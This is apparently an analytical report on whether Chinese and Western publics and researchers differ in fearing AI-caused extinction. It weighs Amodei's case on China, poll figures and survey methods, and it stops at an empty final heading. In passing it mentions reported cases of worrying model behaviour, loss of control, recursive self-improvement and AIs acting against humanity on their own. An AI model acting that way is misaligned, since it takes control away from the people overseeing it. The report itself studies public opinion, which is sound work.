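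Accusing America of using extinction warnings to contain China serves Chinese interests too. Chinese companies want American chips, and the accusation is a good way to argue for access to them. It also lets Chinese officials avoid saying whether they would ever slow their own AI development.

### Why Amodei joins the two demands

Amodei's main reason is that slowing down alone could make things worse. He argues that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead and run the risks the Americans were trying to avoid. The world's safety would then depend on the least careful developer. He sees protecting the lead as part of safety because it gives careful developers time, and he thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

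This argument is logically sound, but it depends on Chinese developers being less careful than American ones. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence for this, and also disputes his description of American companies as "carefully preventing" alignment risks. OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. The Hugging Face break-in, a major reason Amodei changed his mind, was also an American company's failure. He might still be right about China, since a country's scientists can worry about a risk while its companies neglect it, but he would need to provide evidence.

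His second reason is that China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones, even if Chinese projects avoided every accident. Anthropic argues more broadly, in a paper on the United States and China in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

Anyone who would rather live in a democracy can see the appeal of the argument that America must stay ahead in AI because China would abuse a lead. But it can't persuade Beijing, because Chinese strategists can make the same argument about America. Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, did so in August after a former Pentagon official warned that China might use AI as a weapon. Wang replied that this was a thief shouting "stop thief" (贼喊捉贼), given how much the American military had used AI in its war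 with Iran (Suo, 2026, *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”*). If each country believes it must stay ahead because the other would abuse a lead, neither will feel safe slowing down.

### Sharing the fear but not the framing

Several Westerners who share Amodei's fears think his hostility to China makes the danger worse. The forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises an earlier Amodei essay for ignoring the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations. In such a dilemma, one country arms itself for defence, its rival sees this as aggression and arms too, and both end up less safe. Chip controls fit this pattern quite well. Americans may see them as a precaution, but China sees them as an attack on its economy and a reason to build its own chips as fast as possible.

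Shultz supports the embedded evaluators and is glad that Amodei, Altman and Musk are talking to each other about safety. But Shultz objects to a company founder recommending a foreign policy that antagonizes the country whose cooperation on AI safety America most needs. Shultz also criticizes the Chinese government, citing reports that it uses AI for censorship and predictive policing. This criticism is compatible with thinking that China will be more careful with AI if America talks to it.

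Critics who want cooperation still have to say what China would agree to. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) argues that the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other or agreeing on which risks are worst, because a model that helps terrorists endangers both, wherever it comes from. Amodei is closer to this position than his critics suggest. In an interview after the essay, he accepted that America and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. But such a treaty would not limit the speed of AI development, which was the subject of his essay.

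In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) addresses the harder problem of getting China to slow down. Salib accepts the central Chinese complaint, that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib still proposes a tough approach, in which America would threaten to throttle China's AI to get a deal that binds both countries. Because the restrictions would be a bargaining tool, China would have something to gain by agreeing.

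Amodei has not gone that far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he welcomed the new channel for reporting AI incidents to China and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and still wanted America to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". His plan would benefit China somewhat by lowering the risk of an American accident. But he did not offer to relax the controls if China slowed down too, and without such an offer Chinese officials will probably keep calling the plan containment.

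## Whether the Chinese public fears extinction less

Pollsters have mostly asked whether AI does more good than harm, and people in China are far more positive about this than Americans or Europeans. They probably fear extinction less too, but the evidence for that is much weaker. It comes mainly from one survey of students at two universities. Depending on which American poll is used for comparison, the students fear extinction much less than Americans do, slightly less, or more.

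### How many people think AI does more good than harm

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans saw more benefits than risks. The researchers questioned 48,340 people through online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Such panels can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, according to *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. But the differences between countries remained after the survey's researchers controlled for age and education.

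The AI Index also uses a yearly survey in which the polling company Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". In March and April 2025, Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. About 87 percent of respondents in China agreed, up from 78 percent in 2022.

Writers quote different pairs of figures from the AI Index, mostly because they use data from different years. The figures of 83 percent for China and 39 percent for the United States come from Ipsos's 2024 survey, the basis of the previous edition of Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. Claims of "over 85" for China and "under 45" for the United States fit the 2025 survey. The American figure was 35 percent in 2022.

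The Melbourne team finished its interviews about two months before Ipsos began its 2025 wave, yet its Chinese result was 69 percent and Ipsos's was 87. Chinese opinion is unlikely to have moved 18 points in that time, so the gap probably comes from differences between the surveys. The Melbourne team asked about risks to the respondent from a particular application, whereas Ipsos asked about the drawbacks of AI products in general, and the two used different panels. Similar gaps between other AI polls may also reflect survey design rather than opinion.

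Europeans are less positive about AI than the Chinese, but they have been becoming more positive at a similar rate. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement in the Ipsos series rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain.

Americans were still pessimistic about AI in 2026. In September, 53 percent expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent expected the opposite, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 39 percent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, and 18 percent expected a positive one. Annenberg also let people answer that the good and bad would be equal, and 35 percent did, which probably explains much of the gap between its 18 percent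 and Quinnipiac's 34 percent.

### Why optimism doesn't rule out a fear of extinction

Seeing a small chance of catastrophe needn't change someone's answer when asked whether AI will do more good than harm. A person who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and a 95 percent chance of being wonderful can honestly answer that it will do more good.

Some Americans evidently hold both views. In the Quinnipiac poll, 34 percent expected more good than harm and 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Those figures add up to 107, so at least 7 percent gave both answers, and the true overlap is probably larger. In the Ipsos results, 59 percent of respondents worldwide said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52 percent said the products made them nervous, so at least 11 percent said both.

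A person's overall opinion of AI also combines very different expectations. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 57 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for medical research and 16 percent expected it to be bad. For privacy and data security, 6 percent expected a good effect and 69 percent a bad one. Nobody knows how much weight respondents give to extinction when they judge AI overall, or whether they think of it at all.

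Small changes in wording can also change these answers considerably. In January 2023, Monmouth University found only 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put the figure at 48 percent. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile, and Rethink Priorities offered more levels of good and harm to choose from. The 39-point difference between these two American polls is larger than the gap between China and the United States in the Melbourne survey.

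The Chinese lead in optimism is still real, because Ipsos and the Melbourne team each asked people in both countries the same question and found a large gap.

### The survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students

The best Chinese evidence comes from *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), published in the Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief*. Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, on 18–20 April 2024.

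Corvino and Li recruited students through the universities' "Treehole" (树洞) platforms, which only current students can use. Each participant received a randomly chosen payment of 3 to 20 yuan, or about $0.42 to $2.80, through the messaging app WeChat. Linking the payment to a WeChat account helped keep out bots and stop people answering twice. Corvino and Li also threw out responses from people whose stated university or internet address placed them outside the two universities. About 60 percent of the remaining students were men. Neither university publishes its sex ratio, but Corvino and Li had estimated 60 percent beforehand from indirect sources, so they didn't weight the results.

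On extinction, 17 percent of the students agreed or strongly agreed, 64 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 19 percent were neutral or uncertain. It is less clear what they were agreeing with, because the article gives the question as how worried students were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", but reports the answers on a scale of agreement that AI could pose such a threat. A student who thinks AI might well threaten humanity in 2200, but never worries about it, should agree that the threat is possible and still report no worry.

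Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, while 7 percent disagreed. But 85 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it, and 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

They also took extinction more seriously than the 17 percent suggests. When Corvino and Li had them rank the risks of AI by how concerning they were, 27 percent put surveillance or loss of privacy first, and existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices. When Corvino and Li added up the full rankings, misinformation moved ahead of existential risk. One would expect this pattern if a minority were very concerned about extinction and most of the others were not.

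### Five answers beside the American ones

Corvino and Li based their questions on American polls, most directly one by Rethink Priorities, which questioned 2,444 adults from an online pool in April 2023 and used a statistical model to estimate the views of all American adults. That poll repeated parts of a slightly earlier YouGov poll of 1,000 adults. Comparing the students' and Americans' answers to five questions gives a less clear-cut picture than the extinction question alone.

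| Question | Chinese students, April 2024 | US adults, spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI end or threaten humanity? | 17% agree, 64% disagree | YouGov: 44% say extinction is very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities: 22% say at least moderately likely within 50 years, 9% within 10 years |
| Should large-scale AI development pause for six months? | 35% for, 43% against | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities: 51% for, 25% against |
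| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agree, 33% disagree | Rethink Priorities: 67% say at least moderately likely, 40% at least highly likely |
| Do you worry about AI in daily life? | 31% concerned, 49% not very | Rethink Priorities: 28% a fair amount or more, 72% a little or not at all |
| Where does AI rank among causes of extinction? | Last of the causes listed | Last of the specific causes listed |

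YouGov's figure puts Americans 27 points above the students in worry about extinction. Rethink Priorities' figures put them either 5 points above the students or below them, depending on which figure is used. The main difference between the two American polls is that Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by a set date. YouGov's question is the better match because the students weren't given a date either.

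There are two decent reasons to think that at least part of this gap is real. The students only had to agree that AI could threaten humanity, which is a weaker claim than saying that extinction is likely, yet a smaller share of them agreed. And even if every neutral or uncertain student had agreed, the total would have been 36 percent, still below 44.

The students leaned against a pause, while Americans leaned in favour. Age and sex could explain some of the difference, because the student sample was young and mostly male. Among Americans, the oldest group was most in favour of a pause, and men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it. But supporters outnumbered opponents in every American subgroup that Rethink Priorities examined, so age and sex don't fully explain the students' opposition.

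The students and Americans may not differ in whether they expect smarter-than-human AI. Half of the students agreed that it would happen. Two-thirds of Americans thought it at least moderately likely, but only 40 percent thought it highly likely, and someone who agrees that it will happen might choose either "moderately" or "highly" likely. This expectation matters for fear of extinction because people who don't think AI will surpass humans have little reason to fear that it will take over.

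The students were more worried about AI in their daily lives than American adults were. Corvino and Li used Rethink Priorities' wording, but their results include a neutral or uncertain group of about 20 percent. Without that group, 39 percent of the students were concerned, compared with 28 percent of Americans. This worry has little to do with extinction. Rethink Priorities found that expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted everyday worry better than expecting it to cause extinction did, perhaps because people find it easier to picture losing a job.

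AI came last among the named causes of human extinction in both groups. Only 4 percent of Americans picked it as the most likely cause, against 42 percent for nuclear war and 8 percent for a pandemic. The students, who ranked several causes instead of picking one, put "misaligned" AI below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. These rankings don't show how likely people think each cause is. An American could believe that AI will probably end humanity and still pick nuclear war. The two groups look rather similar in their rankings and everyday worry, but very different in their answers about extinction and a pause.

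### What the margin of error leaves out

The usual 95 percent margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people. With p = 0.173 and n = 1,028, the margin is 0.023, or about 2 points. The margin is about 3 points for YouGov's 44 percent and about 4 points for the gap between the two percentages. The gap is 27 points, so chance alone can't explain it.

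That calculation assumes that every student was equally likely to take part. In fact, students chose whether to answer a survey on AI, and that choice could skew the result far more than chance. Suppose 30 percent of all students at the two universities thought AI could threaten humanity, but the others, being keener on AI, were twice as likely to take part. For every 100 students, the 70 others would count as 140, so the worried students would make up 30 out of 170, or about 18 percent of the sample. If the worried students were twice as likely to take part instead, a true figure of 9 percent would produce nearly the same result.

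So a modest difference in who took part could put the true figure anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Corvino and Li don't report how many students saw the invitation, so it's hard to judge how large that difference was. A bigger sample would have reduced random error but not this bias.

Even a perfect sample of these students would not represent China, because they are young, live in Beijing and got through some of the most competitive university admissions in the world. Corvino and Li say the results can't be extended to the wider population, and the survey doesn't show whether older or rural Chinese people are more or less worried than the students. Comparing the students with all American adults also mixes up differences in nationality with differences in age. Younger Americans were more likely than older ones to think that AI might cause extinction, so the gap between students in the two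 countries could be larger than the one in the table.

The surveys were also taken a year apart. The American polls came soon after the open letter calling for a pause, when the subject was in the news. The authors acknowledge that by the time the students answered, the letter was no longer fresh in their minds. If the Chinese survey had come first, the difference might have been smaller.

### What other Chinese surveys have asked

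Support for a pause was similar in an earlier Chinese poll. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports an online survey of 566 people, with responses collected up to 4 April 2023. Twenty-seven percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6 percent wanted to pause research on all large models. Thirty-one percent opposed a pause, and 30 percent thought it wouldn't work.

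That makes 33 percent in favour, very close to the students' 35 percent. The students were more likely to oppose a pause, but Corvino and Li's results have no separate category for people who thought a pause would be useless. Some of the 43 percent of students who opposed it may have done so only because they thought nobody would comply.

Respondents to the 2023 poll were even less typical of China than the students. Only a few months after ChatGPT came out, 92 percent had heard of large AI models and 85 percent had used products based on them. Zeng Yi, who ran the centre and co-wrote the report, had signed the pause letter, so he presumably hoped to find support for it. But the results don't look slanted that way, since 86 percent of respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society.

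In their written comments, respondents who wanted a pause mentioned loss of control, threats to human existence, the future enslavement of humanity and the destruction of the world. The report doesn't give the number of people who mentioned each fear, so the comments show only that, within days of the letter, some educated Chinese people feared extinction and described it in terms a Western campaigner would recognise. Other respondents wrote that even future AI could never have abilities beyond human imagination, and that these concerns were meaningless.

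The closest question to one about extinction in a national survey is in *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy. The center, which is at Tsinghua and also published Li Qiang's glossary, surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025, with quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence. The question asked how threatening 17 security challenges were to China, including uncontrolled general and super AI "becoming a reality".

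Thirty percent rated this a high or very high threat, 31 percent a medium one and 38 percent a low or very low one. It ranked 13th of the 17 by average score, well below competition with the United States, which 60 percent rated a high or very high threat, and slightly below climate change. But it ranked above nuclear war, which 25 percent rated a high or very high threat. The students, by contrast, had put AI below nuclear war as a cause of extinction.

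The two results don't necessarily conflict. The national survey asked about threats to China, and people can see superintelligence as a threat to China without thinking it will kill anyone. They might have in mind unemployment, hacking or an American model that China can't match. It is also unclear how much respondents were judging the likelihood of uncontrolled AI and how much they were judging how bad it would be. The share of Chinese people who fear extinction could therefore be higher or lower than 30 percent. The survey still counts against the idea that hardly anyone in China has thought about the danger.

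The quotas do not correct for education. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024) describes the centre's previous survey, in which 76 percent of the 2,662 respondents had a bachelor's or vocational college degree and only 3 percent had no schooling beyond middle school. Most Chinese adults have no degree. If people with less education see AI differently, an online survey of this kind would mostly miss the difference.

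Other Chinese surveys concentrate on nearer risks. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, cites a survey of more than 7,000 people in which the top worry, chosen by 46 percent, was that relying too much on AI would weaken people's own abilities. Concern about AI taking jobs had fallen from 61 percent to 39 percent. Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, concludes that people in China worry about AI, but about different things than Americans do. That may be right, although people can only choose from the worries a pollster lists.

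International polls often leave China out. For a poll published in June 2026, the London consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, as Chen (2026) notes in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*. A brief search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asked a national Chinese sample about extinction. One may exist, perhaps unpublished or under a title that doesn't mention AI, but for now claims about how many Chinese people fear extinction depend on the student data.

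### American opinion in 2026

Public First did ask Americans about extinction, in a poll of 2,064 adults for the news organisation Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Seventeen percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Politico described these 63 percent as seeing "a real possibility" of destruction, in a passage quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

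"Terrified" is too strong. A person who calls the risk moderate might mean 5 percent or 40 percent, and might not be frightened by it. Counting only those who chose "significant" or "almost certain" gives 37 percent.

It would be tempting to put Politico's 63 percent beside the students' 17 percent and announce a gap of 46 points. But other American polls from 2026 gave very different results:

- 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters said in late May and early June that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
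- 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's September poll.
- 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival in the poll that the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September.

The figures rise as the question gets easier to say yes to. Agreeing that extinction is likely takes a stronger belief than agreeing that there is a moderate risk of it. Concern is the easiest to agree to, because people can be concerned about something very unlikely if it would be bad enough. Rethink Priorities made this criticism of YouGov's 2023 poll, in which 46 percent were concerned that AI might end the human race. Respondents might have meant that they thought this was probable, that it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it.

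Real changes in opinion may also have contributed. Between Jain's poll and Politico's, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. President Trump called the danger a hoax while Politico's poll was under way. People's answers can shift with what they have just read. In an experiment in its 2025 survey, the Center for International Security and Strategy gave some Chinese respondents short news reports about trade with the United States before asking what they thought of that country. Average ratings ranged from 35 out of 100 after negative reports to 50 after neutral ones. Attitudes to AI may be less changeable than that, but a poll taken during an unusually alarming week is a poor guide to what people normally think.

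It is unclear whether American fear of extinction has risen or fallen. It appears to have fallen if YouGov's 44 percent in 2023 is compared with Jain's 27 percent in 2026, but to have risen if YouGov's figure is compared with Politico's 63 percent. Better evidence would come from asking the same people the same question twice, which Annenberg did in 2026, though not about extinction. Between February–March and June–July, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error, but opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent.

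Many Americans who think AI could end humanity also don't seem to think about it much. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. If "fear" means something that affects how people feel or vote, polls on the likelihood of extinction will overstate it.

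Americans generally want more caution. Sixty-four percent said in October that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In Politico's poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted to continue. But respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if it meant falling behind other countries. Chinese respondents asked about a pause may also think about falling behind, and may say no for reasons unrelated to extinction.

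All these 2026 figures on extinction are American, so they don't show what Europeans think. The Ipsos results suggest that many Europeans share Americans' nervousness about AI products, but they may be nervous about privacy, for example, rather than extinction. Chinese people are probably less likely than Americans to expect AI to end humanity, but nobody has measured the difference.

### A survey that would settle the matter

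A good survey would question random samples of adults in China, the United States and at least two European countries during the same weeks. In China, interviewers would need to reach rural and older people in person or by phone, because online panels largely miss them. With 2,000 people in each country, the margin of error on a difference between two countries would be about 3 points, or nearly 4 after the weighting such samples usually need. That is precise enough to distinguish a 27-point gap from a 5-point one. Extra interviews with university students in each country would show whether the Tsinghua and Peking students are typical of Chinese students, and whether students everywhere differ from older people.

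The questionnaire should separate beliefs that existing polls combine. It could ask for the percentage chance that somebody will build AI far more capable than people within 50 years, and then for the chance that such an AI, if built, would cause human extinction. It could also ask how often the respondent worries about this. If Chinese respondents gave a low answer only to the first question, they would be sceptical that superintelligence will be built rather than confident that people could control it.

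The Chinese translation of the survey question should avoid "strong AI" (强人工智能) and "loss of control" (失控), which are too broad. It should describe in ordinary words an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and make clear that extinction means everyone dies. Interviewers could test the wording by asking a few dozen people in each country to explain what they think the question means.

Respondents should also rate nuclear war, pandemics and climate change on the same scale, to show whether a gap on AI only reflects a general difference in optimism. In the Tsinghua centre's 2025 survey, 66 percent of respondents were positive about the world's security over the next five years, so Chinese respondents may give lower estimates for every disaster. If they rated all four dangers 20 points lower than Americans did, the difference would have little to do with AI.

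Pollsters could measure the effect of wording by randomly dividing each sample into three groups. They would ask one group how likely extinction is, another how concerned they are about it, and the third whether they agree that AI could threaten humanity. This would show how much of the gap between the students' 17 percent and Politico's 63 percent comes from the questions. Pollsters could also ask respondents to estimate how many of their fellow citizens expect extinction, as Rethink Priorities did with Americans, because people who hide their own opinion out of embarrassment or self-censorship may be franker about other people's.

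All this would be expensive, but it could start cheaply with one added survey question. The Tsinghua centre has surveyed the Chinese public every year since 2023 and already asks about uncontrolled AI. It could add Quinnipiac's question about human survival, word for word, to its next survey, in the same month that Quinnipiac asks it again in the United States.

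## Whether Chinese and Western AI researchers disagree

Chinese AI researchers probably worry about extinction roughly as much as Western ones do. The evidence is a 2021 Chinese survey that was open to anyone, and international surveys of researchers that combine China with the rest of Asia. Both are poor measures, but neither suggests that Chinese researchers are much less worried.

### The Chinese survey of 2021

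In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng Yi, who later warned the Security Council about extinction, and Sun analysed 1,032 valid survey responses from 18 May to 14 July 2021. About 300 respondents were AI scholars (14 percent) or worked in AI development (15 percent). Of the rest, 27 percent of the total worked in other natural sciences, 5 percent in the humanities and social sciences, and 38 percent in other professions. These figures don't support the paper's description of its respondents as mainly students and scholars connected with AI.

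More than 76 percent of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI was achievable, and the other groups gave similar answers. In the whole sample, 77 percent thought people should develop it and 68 percent thought it posed an existential risk to humanity. People who worked in AI were somewhat less likely than others to see such a risk.

If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent must have given both of those last answers. Zeng seems to have held both views too. Hannas and colleagues expected such a prominent safety advocate to oppose general AI, but found Zeng on record supporting it. About 69 percent of respondents thought that strong AI could live in harmony with humans, so many of those who said yes to "existential risk" probably meant that a catastrophe was possible, not that they expected one.

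Zeng and Sun also invited 63 experts who held honours from Chinese computing and AI organisations. Of those who answered, 81 percent thought strong AI achievable, 79 percent wanted it developed and 72 percent saw an existential risk. With so few respondents, the margin of error on the 72 percent is about 11 points, so the result doesn't show that the experts were more worried than everyone else. Their reasons for seeing a risk included competition with humans for resources, the lack of trustworthy guarantees and people's inability to constrain what the AI does, which are close to the premises of the extinction argument.

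The survey's most popular date for strong AI was 2050, and the second most popular was "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that 89 percent of all respondents, and 88 percent of those in AI, chose "after 2120" or something earlier. This means only that 89 percent gave some date, not that they expected strong AI by 2120 or only after 2120. The 89 percent is also more than the share who had called strong AI achievable, so some people apparently gave a date for something they considered impossible.

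Zeng and Sun compare the 89 percent with dates of 2109 and 2118 from a survey by Toby Walsh, and suggest that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI later than foreign ones. The comparison doesn't work, because "after 2120" has no upper limit. The samples differ too. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Walsh's experts were mostly authors at AI and robotics conferences, while most of the Chinese respondents did not work in AI.

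All these answers date from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zeng and Sun asked the honoured experts which animal's level of intelligence an autonomous AI could reach by 2030. Twenty-one percent said a fruit fly at most, 16 percent said a rat, and 5 percent, or three people, said a human. Few experts would answer that way now. The survey is still useful as a record of what educated Chinese people thought before the subject was in the news. Most of them already accepted that strong AI could threaten human existence.

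The 2021 result is hard to reconcile with a 2024 survey in which 17 percent of Tsinghua and Peking University students agreed that AI could threaten humanity. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. The students were answering about AI in general and could choose a neutral option, while the 2021 respondents had to answer yes or no about an AI at least as capable as a human.

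### What researchers say when they have to give a number

The largest international survey asked for probabilities. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, heard from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each participant received one of three similar questions about extinction:

- How likely is it that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median answer was 5 percent, and 47 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent.
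- How likely is it that people's inability to control advanced AI will lead to that outcome? The median was 10 percent, and 51 percent said at least 10 percent.
- How likely is it that progress in AI will lead to that outcome within 100 years? The median was 5 percent, and 41 percent said at least 10 percent.

These researchers know a lot about AI, but their forecasts are not consistent. They rated extinction from loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI overall, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. This may be because people find a danger more believable when its cause is named.

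The 68 percent of Chinese respondents who said yes can't be matched to any of these figures, because a yes could mean a 1 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. When Grace and her colleagues told all their respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" result such as extinction, and 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance. If the Chinese respondents said yes to any risk of more than a few percent, the two groups had similar views.

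A 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in the 2025 journal version of the paper, is a better match in form. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The linguists had to consider whether such AI would arrive this century, whereas the Chinese question assumed strong AI. This difference complicates the comparison, in which the Chinese respondents appear nearly twice as worried.

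### Researchers educated in Asia and in North America

Grace and her colleagues also compared researchers by the region where they took their first degree. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, those educated in Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task significantly sooner than those educated in North America did. In 2023 the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than that of all other regions combined.

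The table gives the median answers from 2023. For the first five rows, researchers were asked to assume human-level AI and divide 100 percent among five outcomes. The last row comes from the separate questions about extinction.

| Outcome | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
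| Bad on balance | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, asked separately | 10% | 5% |

Researchers educated in Asia were more hopeful about AI overall, which is consistent with polls of the Chinese public. But they were no less worried about the worst outcome, and their median answer to the separate questions about extinction was twice as high.

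The doubling may overstate the difference between the regions, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose everyone in a group answers either 5 percent or 10 percent. The median is 5 if 49 percent of them answer 10, and 10 if 51 percent do. On the general question, 47 percent of all researchers gave at least 10 percent, so a difference of a few percentage points between regions in that share could produce the whole gap.

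The Asian group expected human-level AI sooner, which may also explain part of the gap. An earlier arrival raises the overall chance of extinction even if nobody thinks the AI itself is deadlier. The gap disappeared when everyone had to assume that human-level AI existed.

The 11-year gap between the regions also calls for some caution, because changing the wording of the question moved the forecast by more than that. Half of the participants gave the year by which AI would have a given chance of beating humans at everything, and the other half gave the chance for a given year. The first wording put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Participants in both regions received both versions, so the wording doesn't explain the regional gap.

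The biggest problem is that "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and Chinese researchers could differ from the rest in either direction.

### Whether knowing the arguments makes researchers worry

If researchers worry more once they know the arguments, and fewer Chinese researchers know them, a gap between Chinese and Western researchers could come from different exposure to the arguments rather than disagreement about them. Field provides some evidence on the first condition. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were also less likely to expect future AIs to be tools without goals (29 percent, compared with 41 percent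 of the others).

Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. It had almost no correlation (0.09) with thinking that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Seventy-seven percent of the sample thought these researchers should be concerned, including many who had never heard the term.

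Part of the correlation may come from ten safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the academics, but many were probably worried before they took up the subject.

Field also ran a small experiment that tests cause and effect more directly. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and reading a short passage is different from discussing the subject with colleagues for years. But the result doesn't support the hope that sceptics would be persuaded if they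 just heard the argument.

Even if the correlations were entirely causal, differences in exposure would probably produce only a small national gap. Field did not break the results down by country, so suppose for illustration that 40 percent of Western researchers and 10 percent of Chinese researchers knew about instrumental convergence. Knowing the term is associated with a 12-point difference in the belief that AIs will be mere tools, so the national gap would be 0.30 × 12, or about 4 points. Using the 26-point difference for scalable oversight gives about 8 points. The real difference in exposure could be smaller.

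The 2021 survey also fits the exposure idea badly. Zeng and Sun note that people in China did not widely discuss strong AI or AGI at the time, yet two-thirds of their respondents saw an existential risk when asked directly.

### Who gets asked, and who answers

How a survey recruits people can change its results far more than their nationality seems to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of Grace's first question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical.

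Zeng and Sun's survey has a milder version of this problem. They published it openly, and their team shared it among friends and contacts on WeChat. Friends of people who study AI ethics have probably thought about the subject more than most people, which could have raised the 68 percent figure.

Grace's team did better, because they chose whom to invite and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, but just 15 percent replied. The team compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, which is not a serious shortfall. Industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Their underrepresentation may matter more for China if its company researchers think differently from its academics.

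The team also offered respondents $50, which raised the response rate in a trial. In some countries the payment service could not pay individuals, so people there could only direct the money to charity. If China was one of these countries, the Chinese respondents may have been unusually interested in the topic.

All six venues publish in English. A researcher who writes mainly in Chinese, or works at a company that publishes little, would never have received an invitation. The Chinese researchers who did receive one read the same papers and attend the same conferences as their Western colleagues, so the two groups probably agree more than Chinese and Western researchers in general do.

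Sorting people by where they earned their first degree makes the comparison even less clear. A Tsinghua graduate who has spent 15 years at a laboratory in California counts as Asian, and a professor in Beijing whose first degree is American counts as North American. If people come to share the views of those they work with, this makes the regions look more similar than they are. It could also make them look more different, if the people who emigrate were already the most excited about AI.

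### How large the gap is, and how to measure it

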